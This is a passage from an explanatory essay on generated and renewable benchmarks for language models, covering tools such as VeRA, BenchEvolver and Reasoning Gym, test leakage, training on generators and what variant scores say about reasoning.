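The edited code computes the answer. To check the wording, GPT-4o translates the new question back into code, and the pipeline requires both programs to give the same result. The researchers read samples of each type of edit and found that between 0% and 6.67% of the questions were invalid.

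Most models scored about 95% on the original GSM8K questions and about ten points lower when the values were changed. They did even worse on "imagine" questions. The extra step these require doesn't explain the difficulty, because models did worse on three-step "imagine" questions than on seven-step originals. The unfamiliar format may explain part of it, since most models improved considerably when the solved examples in their prompt included edited questions alongside the originals. The models are now old, with OpenAI's o1 among the strongest, and the newer models tested in VeRA lost almost nothing on GSM8K questions with new values.

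*BenchEvolver* (2026) applies the same idea to programming and measures difficulty instead of asking a judge to predict it. Its seeds come mainly from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems on which frontier models average over 90%. The method works in four steps:

1. A model changes the seed's solution so that the original algorithm is no longer enough.
2. It writes a problem statement and tests to match, and runs the new solution to get the expected outputs.
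3. A slow brute-force program and a separate set of predicted outputs, both based only on the statement, help to expose mistakes.
4. Target models attempt the problem several times, and the script keeps it only if they fail more often than on the seed.

Starting from the solution seems to make problems more likely to be valid. With GPT-5.4-mini as the writer, 97.7% of the accepted problems were valid, compared with 79.3% when it wrote the statement first. Another language model judged validity, so both figures may be somewhat wrong.

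Across eight models, the average score fell from 87.0% on 43 hard seeds to 45.7% on the 55 problems derived from them. For medium seeds, it fell from 96.5% to 69.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hard problems, and its own score fell from 96.5% to 56.8%.

Selecting problems that certain models failed can make those models look worse than they are. The effect seems small here, since the two models used to select the hard problems lost 42.4 points on average and the six others lost 40.9.

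The researchers combined 64 of the new problems with 27 difficult originals into a benchmark called LiveCodeBench-Plus. Scores ranged from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 62.6% for GPT-5.5, so it separates these models well. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only problems that the models solved between 5% and 75% of the time on average. They also stopped every request after 600 seconds, which may have hurt models that reason for longer.

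### Questions built from rules

A generator can also work without seeds. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses generators for 44 tasks, from adding lists of numbers to solving Sudokus, and controls difficulty by changing the size of the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of n disks between pegs one disk at a time, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves from the standard start. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

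For puzzles with more than one solution, a solver lists them all and the script accepts any of them. The benchmark also excludes problems whose shortest answer would exceed the model's output limit. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 255 moves, or about 3,060 tokens, which fits easily.

The guarantee that questions won't repeat is weaker, because different random seeds can produce the same question. Srivastava and colleagues count more than 10¹⁵ combinations of settings and random seeds for every task and conclude that repeats are extremely unlikely. But one task asks the model to place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another, with n from 4 to 12. Unless the generator adds further conditions, that task has only nine different questions.

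GPT-5 scored 97.31% on the easy tasks and 71.68% on the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.21% on the hard tasks, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because GPT-5's results include runs with code tools. *BeyondBench* reports that without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. With tools, their overall scores were only 1.6 points apart. The tools hid most of the difference between the two models, probably because many of these tasks test whether a model can follow a known procedure without making a mistake.

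Larger puzzles were harder for models on some tasks. Models that solved 80–90% of 4 × 4 Sudokus solved fewer than 10% of 9 × 9 ones. But on puzzles where letters stand for digits in a sum, one model's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Longer words add conditions, which may help the solver rule out wrong digits.

In EnigmaForge, Eisner hides a logic puzzle in a set of invented letters and receipts. The generator first chooses the facts, such as which name goes with which crate, and then selects clues until only one set of facts fits them. A program proves this by adding the condition that the intended answer is false and showing that no set of facts satisfies all the conditions. A second program confirms the result by trying every possibility. The generator also checks that every clue is necessary, meaning that removing any one of them would allow another solution.

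Puzzles range from 8 variables to 42, and some versions leave out the question, so the model has to work out what the documents require. Leaving out the question lowered DeepSeek 4.1 Flash's score by 37 points but made no difference to Grok 4.6's. A model succeeds only if it gets every fact right and takes the correct final action. Of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra did best at 80.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 74.2%. A few models' scores are poor measures of their ability because content filters blocked many of their attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 14 of the 600 puzzles.

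Eisner reports that GPT-6 Sol's success without a stated question stayed between 0.95 and 0.98 at every puzzle size. Its overall success rate on the same puzzles was 75.0%, so these figures can't be success rates and probably measure how many facts it recovered. On that measure, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 0.98 to 0.62 as the puzzles grew. Making the puzzles five times larger therefore separated some models but did not lower the score of the model that was best at recovering facts.

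### What a program can label

A question can become easy for models even when its answer is proved. Many logic benchmarks start from a formula that a program or a model turns into a story. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMEval-Logic* that frontier models quickly saturate such benchmarks. In the paper's revised version, models score 97–100% on three of them, TruthQuest, SATBench and ZebraLogic. They attribute this to the stories keeping the shape of the formula, which lets a model find the answer from the wording without much reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because FOLIO, a logic benchmark written by people, barely separates the models either.

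Zhang and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from text to logic. People write short, realistic problems in Chinese, and language models make them harder. Separate models then translate the finished problems into logic, so that a solver can find the answers under expert supervision. As in VeRA, the writer doesn't need to know the answer, but here the text has no built-in translation into logic.

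On the hard questions, no model scored above 16% when answering directly. Letting the models run code raised their scores by 16.7 to 40.1 points, and the best score with any tools was 57.0%. Most models wrote ordinary Python that typically tried every combination and discarded those that broke a rule, so much of the original difficulty was in keeping track of combinations.

Part of the remaining difficulty was turning the rules into correct code, since a solver can give a precise answer to a mistranslated question. The difficulty seems to be split similarly in EnigmaForge, where a simple program that starts from the formal clues recovers almost every fact. The hard part for a language model is therefore likely to be reading the documents and keeping track of the details.

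A program can find the correct answer to a question if the program's writer knows an efficient method or if trying every case is fast enough. In the second case, a model with code tools can usually try every case too. The AIME chip problem shows how making a question small enough for this can remove the need for insight. Each cell of the 5 × 5 grid can be empty, white or black, which gives about 847 billion arrangements. The problem becomes manageable once the solver notices that the colours of the rows and columns determine the whole arrangement. A writer who missed this could still find the answer to a 3 × 3 version by checking all 19,683 arrangements, but the solver could do the same without noticing it either.

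A program can also make hard questions by starting from the answer. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors. Larger primes make the question as hard as the tester likes, but beyond a certain size it mostly tests how much computing power the solver has.

Programming problems avoid part of this trade-off. A brute-force program is slow but easy to get right, so it can check a clever solution on small inputs. The hidden tests can then use inputs that are too large for brute force. The extra difficulty in *BenchEvolver* seems to involve more than longer calculations. Six programming-contest experts reviewed a larger pool of its problems and found 30 categories of algorithms and data structures, compared with 19 in the seeds.

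The same check could work for mathematics. A script could compare the formula for the chip problem with a full count on every grid up to 3 × 3, and the question could then use a much larger grid. This would test the formula at several points instead of only at the seed. A solver working by hand would still need the idea about rows and columns. A model with code tools could count the small grids and look for a pattern, but that would still require more than trying every case.

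## When models are trained on the generator

A developer can use a generator to make training questions as easily as a tester can use it to make a test. The triangle family has 2,450 cases with whole-number radii and R up to 100, and the rule 6Rr gives the correct answer to every one. Once a model has learned that rule, testing it on another thousand questions from the family gives the tester no new information.

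A model can score well without even learning the rule. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 training questions from the triangle family, with every case equally likely. A new test question then has a 98% chance of repeating a pair of radii from the training set, so a model that had only memorized the answers would score about 98%. The apple family's 48 million members offer little more protection against memorization, because only 4,851 pairs of numbers affect the answer.

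Extra draws are still useful while a model is unreliable. *PotARCin* (2026) describes an experiment on 20 puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had passed every test on all 20. When the researchers drew ten sets of tests for each puzzle, the model failed at least one set on 15 of the puzzles, and its average accuracy was 70%. Part of the fall from 100% is regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had just solved, but one pass was still weak evidence that the model had mastered a puzzle's rule.

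### How a program rewards a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks the model's answers during training. One round has four steps:

1. The generator draws a question.
2. The model writes several answers.
3. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

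Any program that can label a test question can also reward a model's answers during training, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy. Cheng and colleagues present training data as a second use for their specifications.

A common algorithm called GRPO compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

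If all of a model's answers to a question are correct, none scores above the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. With eight answers per question, a model that is right half the time gives both right and wrong answers on over 99% of questions, while a model that is right 99% of the time does so on only about 8%.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a model trained to sort lists of numbers. With the difficulty fixed at a low level, the share of questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong eventually fell to zero, and learning stalled. The paper's method moves on to harder questions once the model gets at least 90% right at the current top level. Questions that are too easy are also a problem for testers whose models have mastered a family.

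### New levels of old games

A model trained on a generator can be tested on two kinds of unseen question. Held-out draws are new questions from the families used in training. If the draws don't repeat training cases, a high score on them supports the claim that the model learned something that works across those families. Held-out families are families the developer left out of training. A claim that the training improved reasoning more widely requires testing on these families.

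Researchers who train programs to play video games encountered this distinction earlier. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games whose levels come from a generator. For each game, the team trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

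They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, the agents proved to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. A model trained on a fixed list of questions could likewise do well on that list without learning the general skill.

The figure of 10,000 levels probably doesn't apply to language models, which have already learned a lot of mathematics before this kind of training starts. But it shows that a generator gives little protection if developers can use it too. A computer can draw 10,000 questions from a VeRA family in a minute or two, so a developer can easily collect enough to close a gap of this kind.

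Procgen's usual test uses new levels of the same 16 games, so a good score doesn't show that an agent can play a different game. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition that added four secret games. Participants submitted training code instead of finished agents. To measure generalization, the organizers used this code to train agents on 200 levels of each game, then tested them on 1,000 randomly drawn levels. Across all 20 games, the winning team scored 0.61 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for the organizers' baseline.

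The secret games tested whether a training method works on games its designers had not seen. But every agent practised on a game before being tested on it, so the result doesn't show that skill at one game carries over to another.

### Reasoning Gym and unseen families

For language models, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, published over 100 generators with checking programs, covering areas such as algebra, logic and games. In one experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on several tasks from one area and tested it on a task from the same area that they had left out:

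| Area | Before training | After training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% | +11.7 |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% | +7.4 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% | +6.3 |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% | +2.0 |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% | +3.3 |

All five scores rose, but each comes from a single held-out task with 50 questions, so one question changes a score by two percentage points. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the gain on games, from 0% to 3.3%, shows that training created an entirely new ability, but so small a gain is weak evidence for that.

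Models trained on one area were also tested on others. Scores rose in 13 of 16 comparisons and fell slightly in three. Training on algorithms raised algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. These are large gains on families the model had never practised, but some of the improvement may come from learning to present answers correctly. The training also rewarded correct formatting, which partly explains why rewards jumped at the start. If the marking script couldn't find some of the model's answers before training, the starting scores were too low. Counting unreadable answers before and after training would show how much this mattered.

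Established benchmarks give a more independent check. After training on Reasoning Gym's mathematics tasks, the same Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, far more than chance would explain, while a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, less than half the standard error of either score. Only the Qwen model's gain on MATH is large enough to show that the training carried over to outside questions.

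### More questions or more families

Zeng and colleagues tested directly whether training on more families helps. They built 400 generators by hand and set aside 50 as a test, with 50 questions from each. They trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four became more accurate on the unseen families as the number of training families grew. A single generator can produce as many questions as anyone wants, so the improvement must come from the variety of families.

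Training on all 400 generators also improved results on outside benchmarks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was no longer improving much from training on a fixed set of about 136,000 problems. After 1,100 GPU-hours of training on the generators, its average score across six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continuing on the fixed set instead raised it by 0.49 points after another 3,600 GPU-hours.

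Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, found a much weaker effect of variety. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.2 on outside benchmarks before training, 50.2 after training on 50 families and 50.4 after training on 300. Both runs used 6,400 training questions, so going from 50 to 300 families also cut the questions per family from 128 to about 21. Their test questions came from outside benchmarks, whereas the 50 unseen families in Zeng and colleagues' experiment came from the same collection as the training families and probably resembled them in style. More families may therefore help most on tasks that look like the training tasks.

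Xiang and colleagues also chained tasks from the same 300 families. If one program outputs a list and another takes a list as input, a script can join them into a longer question and still compute the answer. Training on these chains raised the average benchmark score to 51.9. The model trained on single tasks earned higher rewards during training, which they interpret as overfitting. But single tasks are easier than chains, so we would expect higher rewards even without overfitting, which makes the benchmark scores better evidence than the rewards.

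*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also compares adding training examples per family with adding more families. Families that were hard with 10 training examples each often stayed hard with 100. Training on 193 families instead of 60 helped one of three model designs on 19 of 50 test families and hurt it on one. The other two designs improved on only seven or eight.

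How far training carries over also depends on how different the new family is. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped models a lot with harder questions from familiar kinds of problem, modestly with questions that combined several learned skills, and hardly at all with questions that needed a new strategy. These results come from particular models and training runs in 2025, so they may not hold for later models. But they suggest that "unseen family" is too broad a label, since a new family may need a familiar method or a different one.

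Descriptions of training data can also blur the difference between questions and families. According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), people use "environment scaling" for collecting more attempts at the same tasks, for adding tasks under fixed rules and for creating new sets of rules. It is clearer to report results on known and new families separately, as *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) does. The researchers trained on 13 types of Reasoning Gym task, then tested on the hardest setting of those 13 and on 10 types left out of training.

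### What secrecy can protect

The advice from Cheng and colleagues to keep test families and sampling keys private, with hashes for later audits, is part of a wider plan in the first version of their paper. They also recommend publishing the framework code and a separate set of families for training. Each measure has a different weakness:

| Measure | What it helps prevent | What it doesn't prevent |
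|---|---|---|
| Public framework code | Unnoticed faults in how the software draws and checks questions | Developers building similar generators |
| Public training families | Confusion over which families are open for training | Training on other families |
| Private evaluation families | Developers running the test's own programs | Developers rebuilding a family from its seed |
| Secret sampling keys | Anyone working out the next questions in advance | Training on the whole family |
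| Published hashes | Unnoticed changes to files after the test | Faulty questions or earlier leaks |

Keeping a family private gives little protection unless its seed is private too. At about $11 per seed, a developer could use the public framework to turn all 30 problems from one year's AIME into generators for roughly $330. That is very little for training data. Zeng and colleagues cite one set of about 103,000 mathematics problems that cost $138,000 and took 127,000 GPU-hours to build. The developer's generators wouldn't match the tester's exactly, but a model trained on them would still learn 6Rr.

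An auditor can use a hash to detect a changed file only if someone outside the testing team had the hash before the test. The hash should cover the sample indexes as well as the programs, or the tester could draw ten sets of questions and report the one with the most striking result. The key also has to be long and random. If it is a number below a billion, anyone who knows the format can find it within minutes by hashing every possibility.

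Secrecy also conflicts with the paper's advice to release the specifications and the identifiers of the questions used, so that others can reproduce the results. A tester can follow both recommendations by keeping everything private during a round of tests and publishing it afterwards. But the published families are no longer private, so the next round needs new ones.

### Testing a model on its maker's computers

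The guidelines leave out a simpler kind of leak. Many of the strongest models run only on their providers' computers, so a tester has to send the questions to the provider, which can record them even though it never receives the answer key. One variant of the triangle problem reveals the whole computation, and a capable model could write the generator from it, so changing the radii for the next test wouldn't help.

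The version under test can't benefit from this because its training is already over, but later versions could. If a tester runs all the models on new families within a few days, the comparison is fair. Reusing those families a few months later may favour providers that trained on the recorded questions. A contract can forbid such training, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether providers comply.

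Cheng and colleagues suggest an online service that draws new variants for every test. This stops developers from memorizing one list, but each run gives them more examples. A developer who runs the test 50 times and gets two variants per family each time has 100 examples of every family. Limiting the number of runs would slow this down.

A tester can avoid the leak by running the model on a computer that the provider can't observe. This is easy with freely downloadable models, and the Procgen organizers did something similar by running participants' code themselves. For other models, the provider would have to hand over the model or agree to a sealed system that hides the questions from the provider and prevents the tester from copying the model. Cheng and colleagues mention sealed systems as an option but don't explain how to set one up.

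### When to replace a family

If nobody has trained on a family and models haven't mastered it, a tester only needs to draw new questions from it. A cautious tester would replace a family after any round in which a provider could record its questions. Replacing families that often may be unnecessary, and a tester can measure whether it is.

One way to detect whether questions have leaked into training is to build twice as many families as the first round needs, use a random half, and keep the rest unseen. When new models appear, the tester gives them both halves. The halves should be about equally difficult, so a clearly higher score on the used half would suggest that its questions had leaked. If accuracy varies between families with a standard deviation of 30 points, the check needs about 140 families in each half for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage. Comparing the new model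 with an older one on the same families would reduce that number, because it removes much of the variation in difficulty between families. Each check exposes the unseen half, so it works only once per set of families.

Programs for 280 families would cost about $3,100 at VeRA's price per AIME seed. The main expense would be mathematicians' time to write the private seeds. If each seed takes two days, 280 would take one person more than two years. Zeng and colleagues tried having frontier models build new generators automatically, but found it hard to keep the questions clear and the programs reliable without human help, so they wrote all 400 generators by hand.

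Chaining private programs, as Xiang and colleagues did for training, could produce new families with less work. The *OMEGA* results suggest that such combinations can still be hard for models that can solve each part. But developers can also train models on chains, and a model that has learned to carry results from one step to the next may solve new chains easily.

The tester usually pays for replacements, while a developer who records the questions gets useful training material for free. Running the tests can also be expensive. The final round of the Procgen competition tested ten teams on 20 games, with three trials per game in each of two tracks, for a total of 1,200 training runs of up to two GPU-hours each. A shared evaluator could spread such costs over many developers, and charging them for each test would discourage repeated runs. Publishing retired families as training data would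 at least give everyone access to them, not just the developers who had recorded the questions.

Even a family of problems kept completely secret will eventually become too easy. A model that can derive 6Rr for itself will solve every triangle in the family without having seen one, and the tester will then need a harder computation. The study of 60 benchmarks found no detectable sign that keeping test data private delays saturation.

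## What the results say about reasoning

A model that can derive 6Rr and a model that has only learned the formula give the same answer for every triangle in the family. The evidence isn't enough to conclude that a model reasons if its scores hold up on variants, or that it doesn't if they fall, though people draw both conclusions.

### The case for pattern matching

GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, makes the best-known case for the first inference. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, because a solver with a familiar goal might only be remembering a solution or copying steps it has seen. They hypothesize that a language model finds the training examples closest to the question and imitates their steps. They accept that this goes beyond memorizing words, since models can match fairly abstract steps, but they don't count it as formal reasoning.

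Part of their evidence is that models' scores change when only the names or numbers in a problem change. They wouldn't expect so much variation from a pupil who understood the mathematics, but they report no tests of pupils.

GSM-Symbolic also tested models on longer questions. One asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. A harder version lowers the price again after 25 minutes, and the hardest also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and by more each time.

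In another example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question, each without the distracting clause, some models improved little and others improved a lot.

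Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Chance alone can produce the spread in scores between versions of the test, and occasional mistakes can produce much of the fall in scores on longer questions. The basic phone-call question takes about four arithmetic operations, the next version seven and the hardest nine. A solver who gets each operation right 97% of the time would score 89%, 81% and 76%, however it chose the operations. A constant error rate doesn't explain why the fall gets steeper, but the percentages and conditions in the longer questions may be harder than multiplication.

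*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* defends the models' mistakes on questions with irrelevant clauses, arguing that a reader can reasonably assume a detail such as the size of the fruit matters. This defence works for some clauses, but it is weak for the kiwi question, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. Perhaps the models learned to use every number in a question because school problems usually require it. That habit leads to mistakes, but it doesn't prove that a model can't reason.

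The re-test by Długosz and colleagues is awkward for both sides. The researchers gave the eight models whose scores had changed significantly four other prompts, with reworded examples, a more structured layout or answers written as code. For five of the eight, the change was no longer significant with any of them. If those models had been unable to apply a method to new numbers, rewording the examples shouldn't have helped. But if the standard wording brings back remembered solutions, this is roughly the result we would expect. (A change that isn't significant can still be real, especially with only 100 original questions.)

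The hypothesis is also hard to test as it stands. A contest student who recognises a triangle problem as one to solve by calculating the same length in two ways is also matching an abstract pattern, and most people would call that reasoning. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) gives "reasoning" as an example of a research area without precise definitions.

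Better evidence would connect a model's successes to its training data, which changing the numbers in a question can't do by itself. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite two studies that made this connection. One found that models did better on material that appeared more often in training. The other found that whole chains of calculation appeared in the training data much more often for questions the model got right.

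The GSM-Symbolic results support only the claim that some 2024 models were sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. GSM-Symbolic concludes that the models' reasoning "may be" closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logic, which is a more cautious conclusion than many people draw when they cite it.

### People and the monster problems

Failing a variant doesn't prove that a solver can't reason, because many people fail variants too. Psychologists have studied this with isomorphs, problems with the same structure but different stories.

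The best-known set comes from the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves disks between pegs and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. In one isomorph, three monsters of different sizes hold globes of different sizes, and the solver changes the size of one globe at a time. If two globes are the same size, the solver may change only the one held by the larger monster. The solver may not change a globe to the same size as one held by a larger monster.

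These rules are equivalent to the Hanoi rules. Each monster corresponds to a disk, with the largest monster as the smallest disk, and each globe size corresponds to a peg. With three disks, both problems have the same 27 positions and the same legal moves between them.

In experiments that Hayes, Simon and Kotovsky published in 1977 and 1985, people solved the version with disks in less than two minutes on average. They took about 14 minutes when the monsters passed globes to each other, and about half an hour when the monsters changed the globes' sizes. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tried a wider range of isomorphs and found differences in difficulty of up to 16 to 1, with the original disks and pegs the easiest.

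In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the globes on a screen solved the size-changing problem in half the time it took people using pencil and paper. Seeing the current position probably leaves more memory free for the rules.

These experiments measured how long people took, while the AI benchmarks measure correct answers, but under a time limit, people who work too slowly get fewer correct answers. At the AIME's pace of 12 minutes per problem, a person with average times would solve the disk problem and run out of time on both monster problems, which wouldn't show that the person can't reason.

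The comparison doesn't excuse every failure, though, because the monster problems change the whole story, while many variants change little except the numbers. Few people who can solve the triangle problem with radii 13 and 6 would fail with 14 and 5. It would be even stranger for a person to count the 902 chip placements on a 5 × 5 grid and then fail on a grid of two cells, as DeepSeek V3.2 did.

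### When scores hold up

The opposite inference, from correct answers to reasoning, is even weaker. A one-line program that multiplies 6, R and r gives the correct answer for every triangle in the family without reasoning about triangles.

Changing the condition is a better test. If the angle inside the triangle is 60° instead of 90°, with R = 15 and r = 5, the correct answer is 600, but the formula gives 450. A model that answers 450 has used the formula where it doesn't apply. One that answers 600 has either worked out the new case or learned a more general formula, perhaps by training on questions with other angles. A correct answer is therefore stronger evidence of reasoning if the model hasn't practised such questions, but outsiders rarely know whether it has.

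High scores on easy families support only modest claims about reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* rejects the original paper's conclusion, but it also says that near-perfect scores on those questions don't prove that models "truly reason", since the questions only need elementary arithmetic.

### Which claims a test can support

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers.

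Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of the benchmarks. About 78% of all the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example and consider it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics. It is less clear how well it measures logical reasoning, because a model can also fail through poor reading or bad arithmetic. They suggest letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. For a triangle variant, a model could then write 6 × 14 × 5 instead of 420, so a multiplication error wouldn't count as a failure of method.

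The review also suggests that the AIME's convenient numbers make its problems unrepresentative for testing how well a model does mathematics with whatever numbers turn up. Scores on variants with less convenient numbers can therefore be a good measure of skill, even though the added difficulty can make them a poor measure of familiarity with the original problems.

Construct validity also requires two tests of the same trait to agree. Apart from MiniMax M2's, the models' drops on the two AIME years mostly don't agree, so a drop on one contest is weak evidence that a model is brittle in general.

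A test can also be valid for its own questions and still not support a broad claim. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street story that claims to show everything in the world. Generating new variants of a benchmark's questions doesn't widen the range of subjects it covers.

The table sets out what a high score supports under different designs:

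| Test design | Claim it supports | What else could explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| New draws from one family | The model can do this computation with new values | A formula learned for that family |
| Repeated answers to several variants | The model does it consistently | A learned formula, or a narrow range of easy values |
| A changed condition or computation | The model notices when the old method stops working | Practice on the changed version |
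| Families left out of training | The skill carries over to other problems | Close similarity to the training families |
| Many unfamiliar kinds of task from independent writers | A broader reasoning ability | A choice of tasks that happens to suit the model |

VeRA's equivalent variants belong in the first row, so they test robustness within families. Testers can combine designs, but even good results on unseen mathematics families would be little evidence of ability in planning or legal argument. A claim about reasoning in general needs evidence from the last row, which a collection of contest problems can't provide, however many variants each problem has.

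### Answers that no program can compute

These generated questions also leave out much of what people mean by reasoning, because code has to compute the answers. Cheng and colleagues expect the approach to extend from contest mathematics to code reasoning, constraint puzzles, quantitative science and plans that a program can check. It doesn't cover proofs, commonsense questions or conceptual multiple-choice questions unless the answers come from another source.

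Even in mathematics, a correct final number is little evidence of how the model got there. A solver might count the chip placements on a few small grids, guess the formula from the pattern and give the right answer for 5 × 5 without knowing why the formula works. Both the AIME and VeRA would give that answer full marks. Testing with new values catches a guessed formula that fits only the seed problem, but it can't distinguish a correct guess from a formula the solver understands.

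Proof checkers could fill part of this gap. Programs such as Lean check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so they can grade an argument that nobody has seen before. A renewable proof test would still need a supply of new statements that are neither trivial nor too hard. The generator wouldn't have to determine which statements are true if the test accepted either a proof or a disproof of each one.

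Explanations and judgement are harder to test with renewable benchmarks, because no program can compute whether an explanation would help a confused pupil, or which of two reasonable plans a company should choose. People or other models have to mark these answers, so the cost of marking grows with the number of questions.

A test also measures something different when the model can run code, since a short program can replace the casework in the polygon problem. Reports should therefore always list the tools the model had alongside its score. If a company's system will run code, a score obtained without tools may badly underestimate the system's performance.

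### New theorems and miscounted mugs

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean. The models can't have recalled a published proof, because none existed. Lean checked the argument, so a faulty answer key can't explain the success either.

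This is a much stronger argument against "models can't reason" than any score on GSM-Symbolic variants. It fits Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition, because the models took logical steps to reach a novel goal. If this counts as pattern matching over very abstract patterns, then pattern matching can produce new mathematics, and calling it that no longer implies a limit on what models can do. The 2024 paper may still have been right about the much weaker models it tested.

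Current models still fail easy questions, however. Kelly and colleagues introduce Humanity's First Exam by contrasting such failures with formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Even the most reliable public model they tested gave at least one wrong answer in 7.6% of the benchmark's families of elementary questions. The models that prove theorems may not be the ones that fail at tasks such as counting coffee mugs, but one model could do both without contradiction.

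A single valid proof of an open problem is evidence of ability, even if most attempts fail. For example, a system that could prove a certain theorem only once in a thousand attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 5,000 independent attempts, and a proof checker could reject the failures. If the same system had to answer once, with nobody checking, it would almost always give an invalid proof. These numbers are only an illustration, and OpenAI's success rate may have been far higher.

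Reliability is the chance of getting the answer right every time. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, has a 99.8% chance of solving a question at least once in four tries but only a 41% chance of solving it all four times. Reporting just one of these figures could make the model look nearly perfect or rather poor. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation where the best results came from answers the models were unlikely to give, so the models could do the tasks, but not reliably.

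Repeated attempts can help show why a model scores lower on variants. If it fails a variant 20 times in a row, it probably lacks a method for those values, or the question is faulty. If it succeeds in 12 of the 20 attempts, it has a workable method but applies it unreliably. Avg@5, which averages the scores from five attempts, doesn't separate these cases, so testers should also publish the result of each attempt.

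### Why Hardt trusts rankings more than scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults.

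Part of his answer is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores mean little outside the benchmark. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a test of this idea. Hardt's group built ImageNot, an image collection that matches ImageNet in size and number of categories but is otherwise as different as possible. Its labels are also noisy, because the group chose images by how well the surrounding captions matched each category. Well-known image-recognition designs ranked in exactly the same order on both collections, and each improved on earlier designs by a similar amount on both.

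The researchers in that experiment controlled what each design learned from, but people testing language models don't know what was in the training data. Hardt warns in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that models with more exposure to material like the test can gain an advantage, so even the ranking may be wrong. MiniMax M2's near-tie with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original AIME 2024 problems is probably an example. Most of the other models kept roughly the same order on the variants, which fits Hardt's view that rankings are more reliable than scores.

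Fresh variants therefore reduce the problem that Hardt's book describes, since no model has seen the exact questions, but they don't remove it, because a developer may have trained a model on similar families of questions.

Rankings also need a measure that still separates the models. Hu gives the example of ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest tasks. Contest scores separate its ten best agents, but all ten tie if the marking only records whether an agent beat the median human. A ranking can also correctly identify the strong models but be no use for picking the best one, as with the top ten on SWE-bench Verified.

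### What a buyer or regulator can conclude

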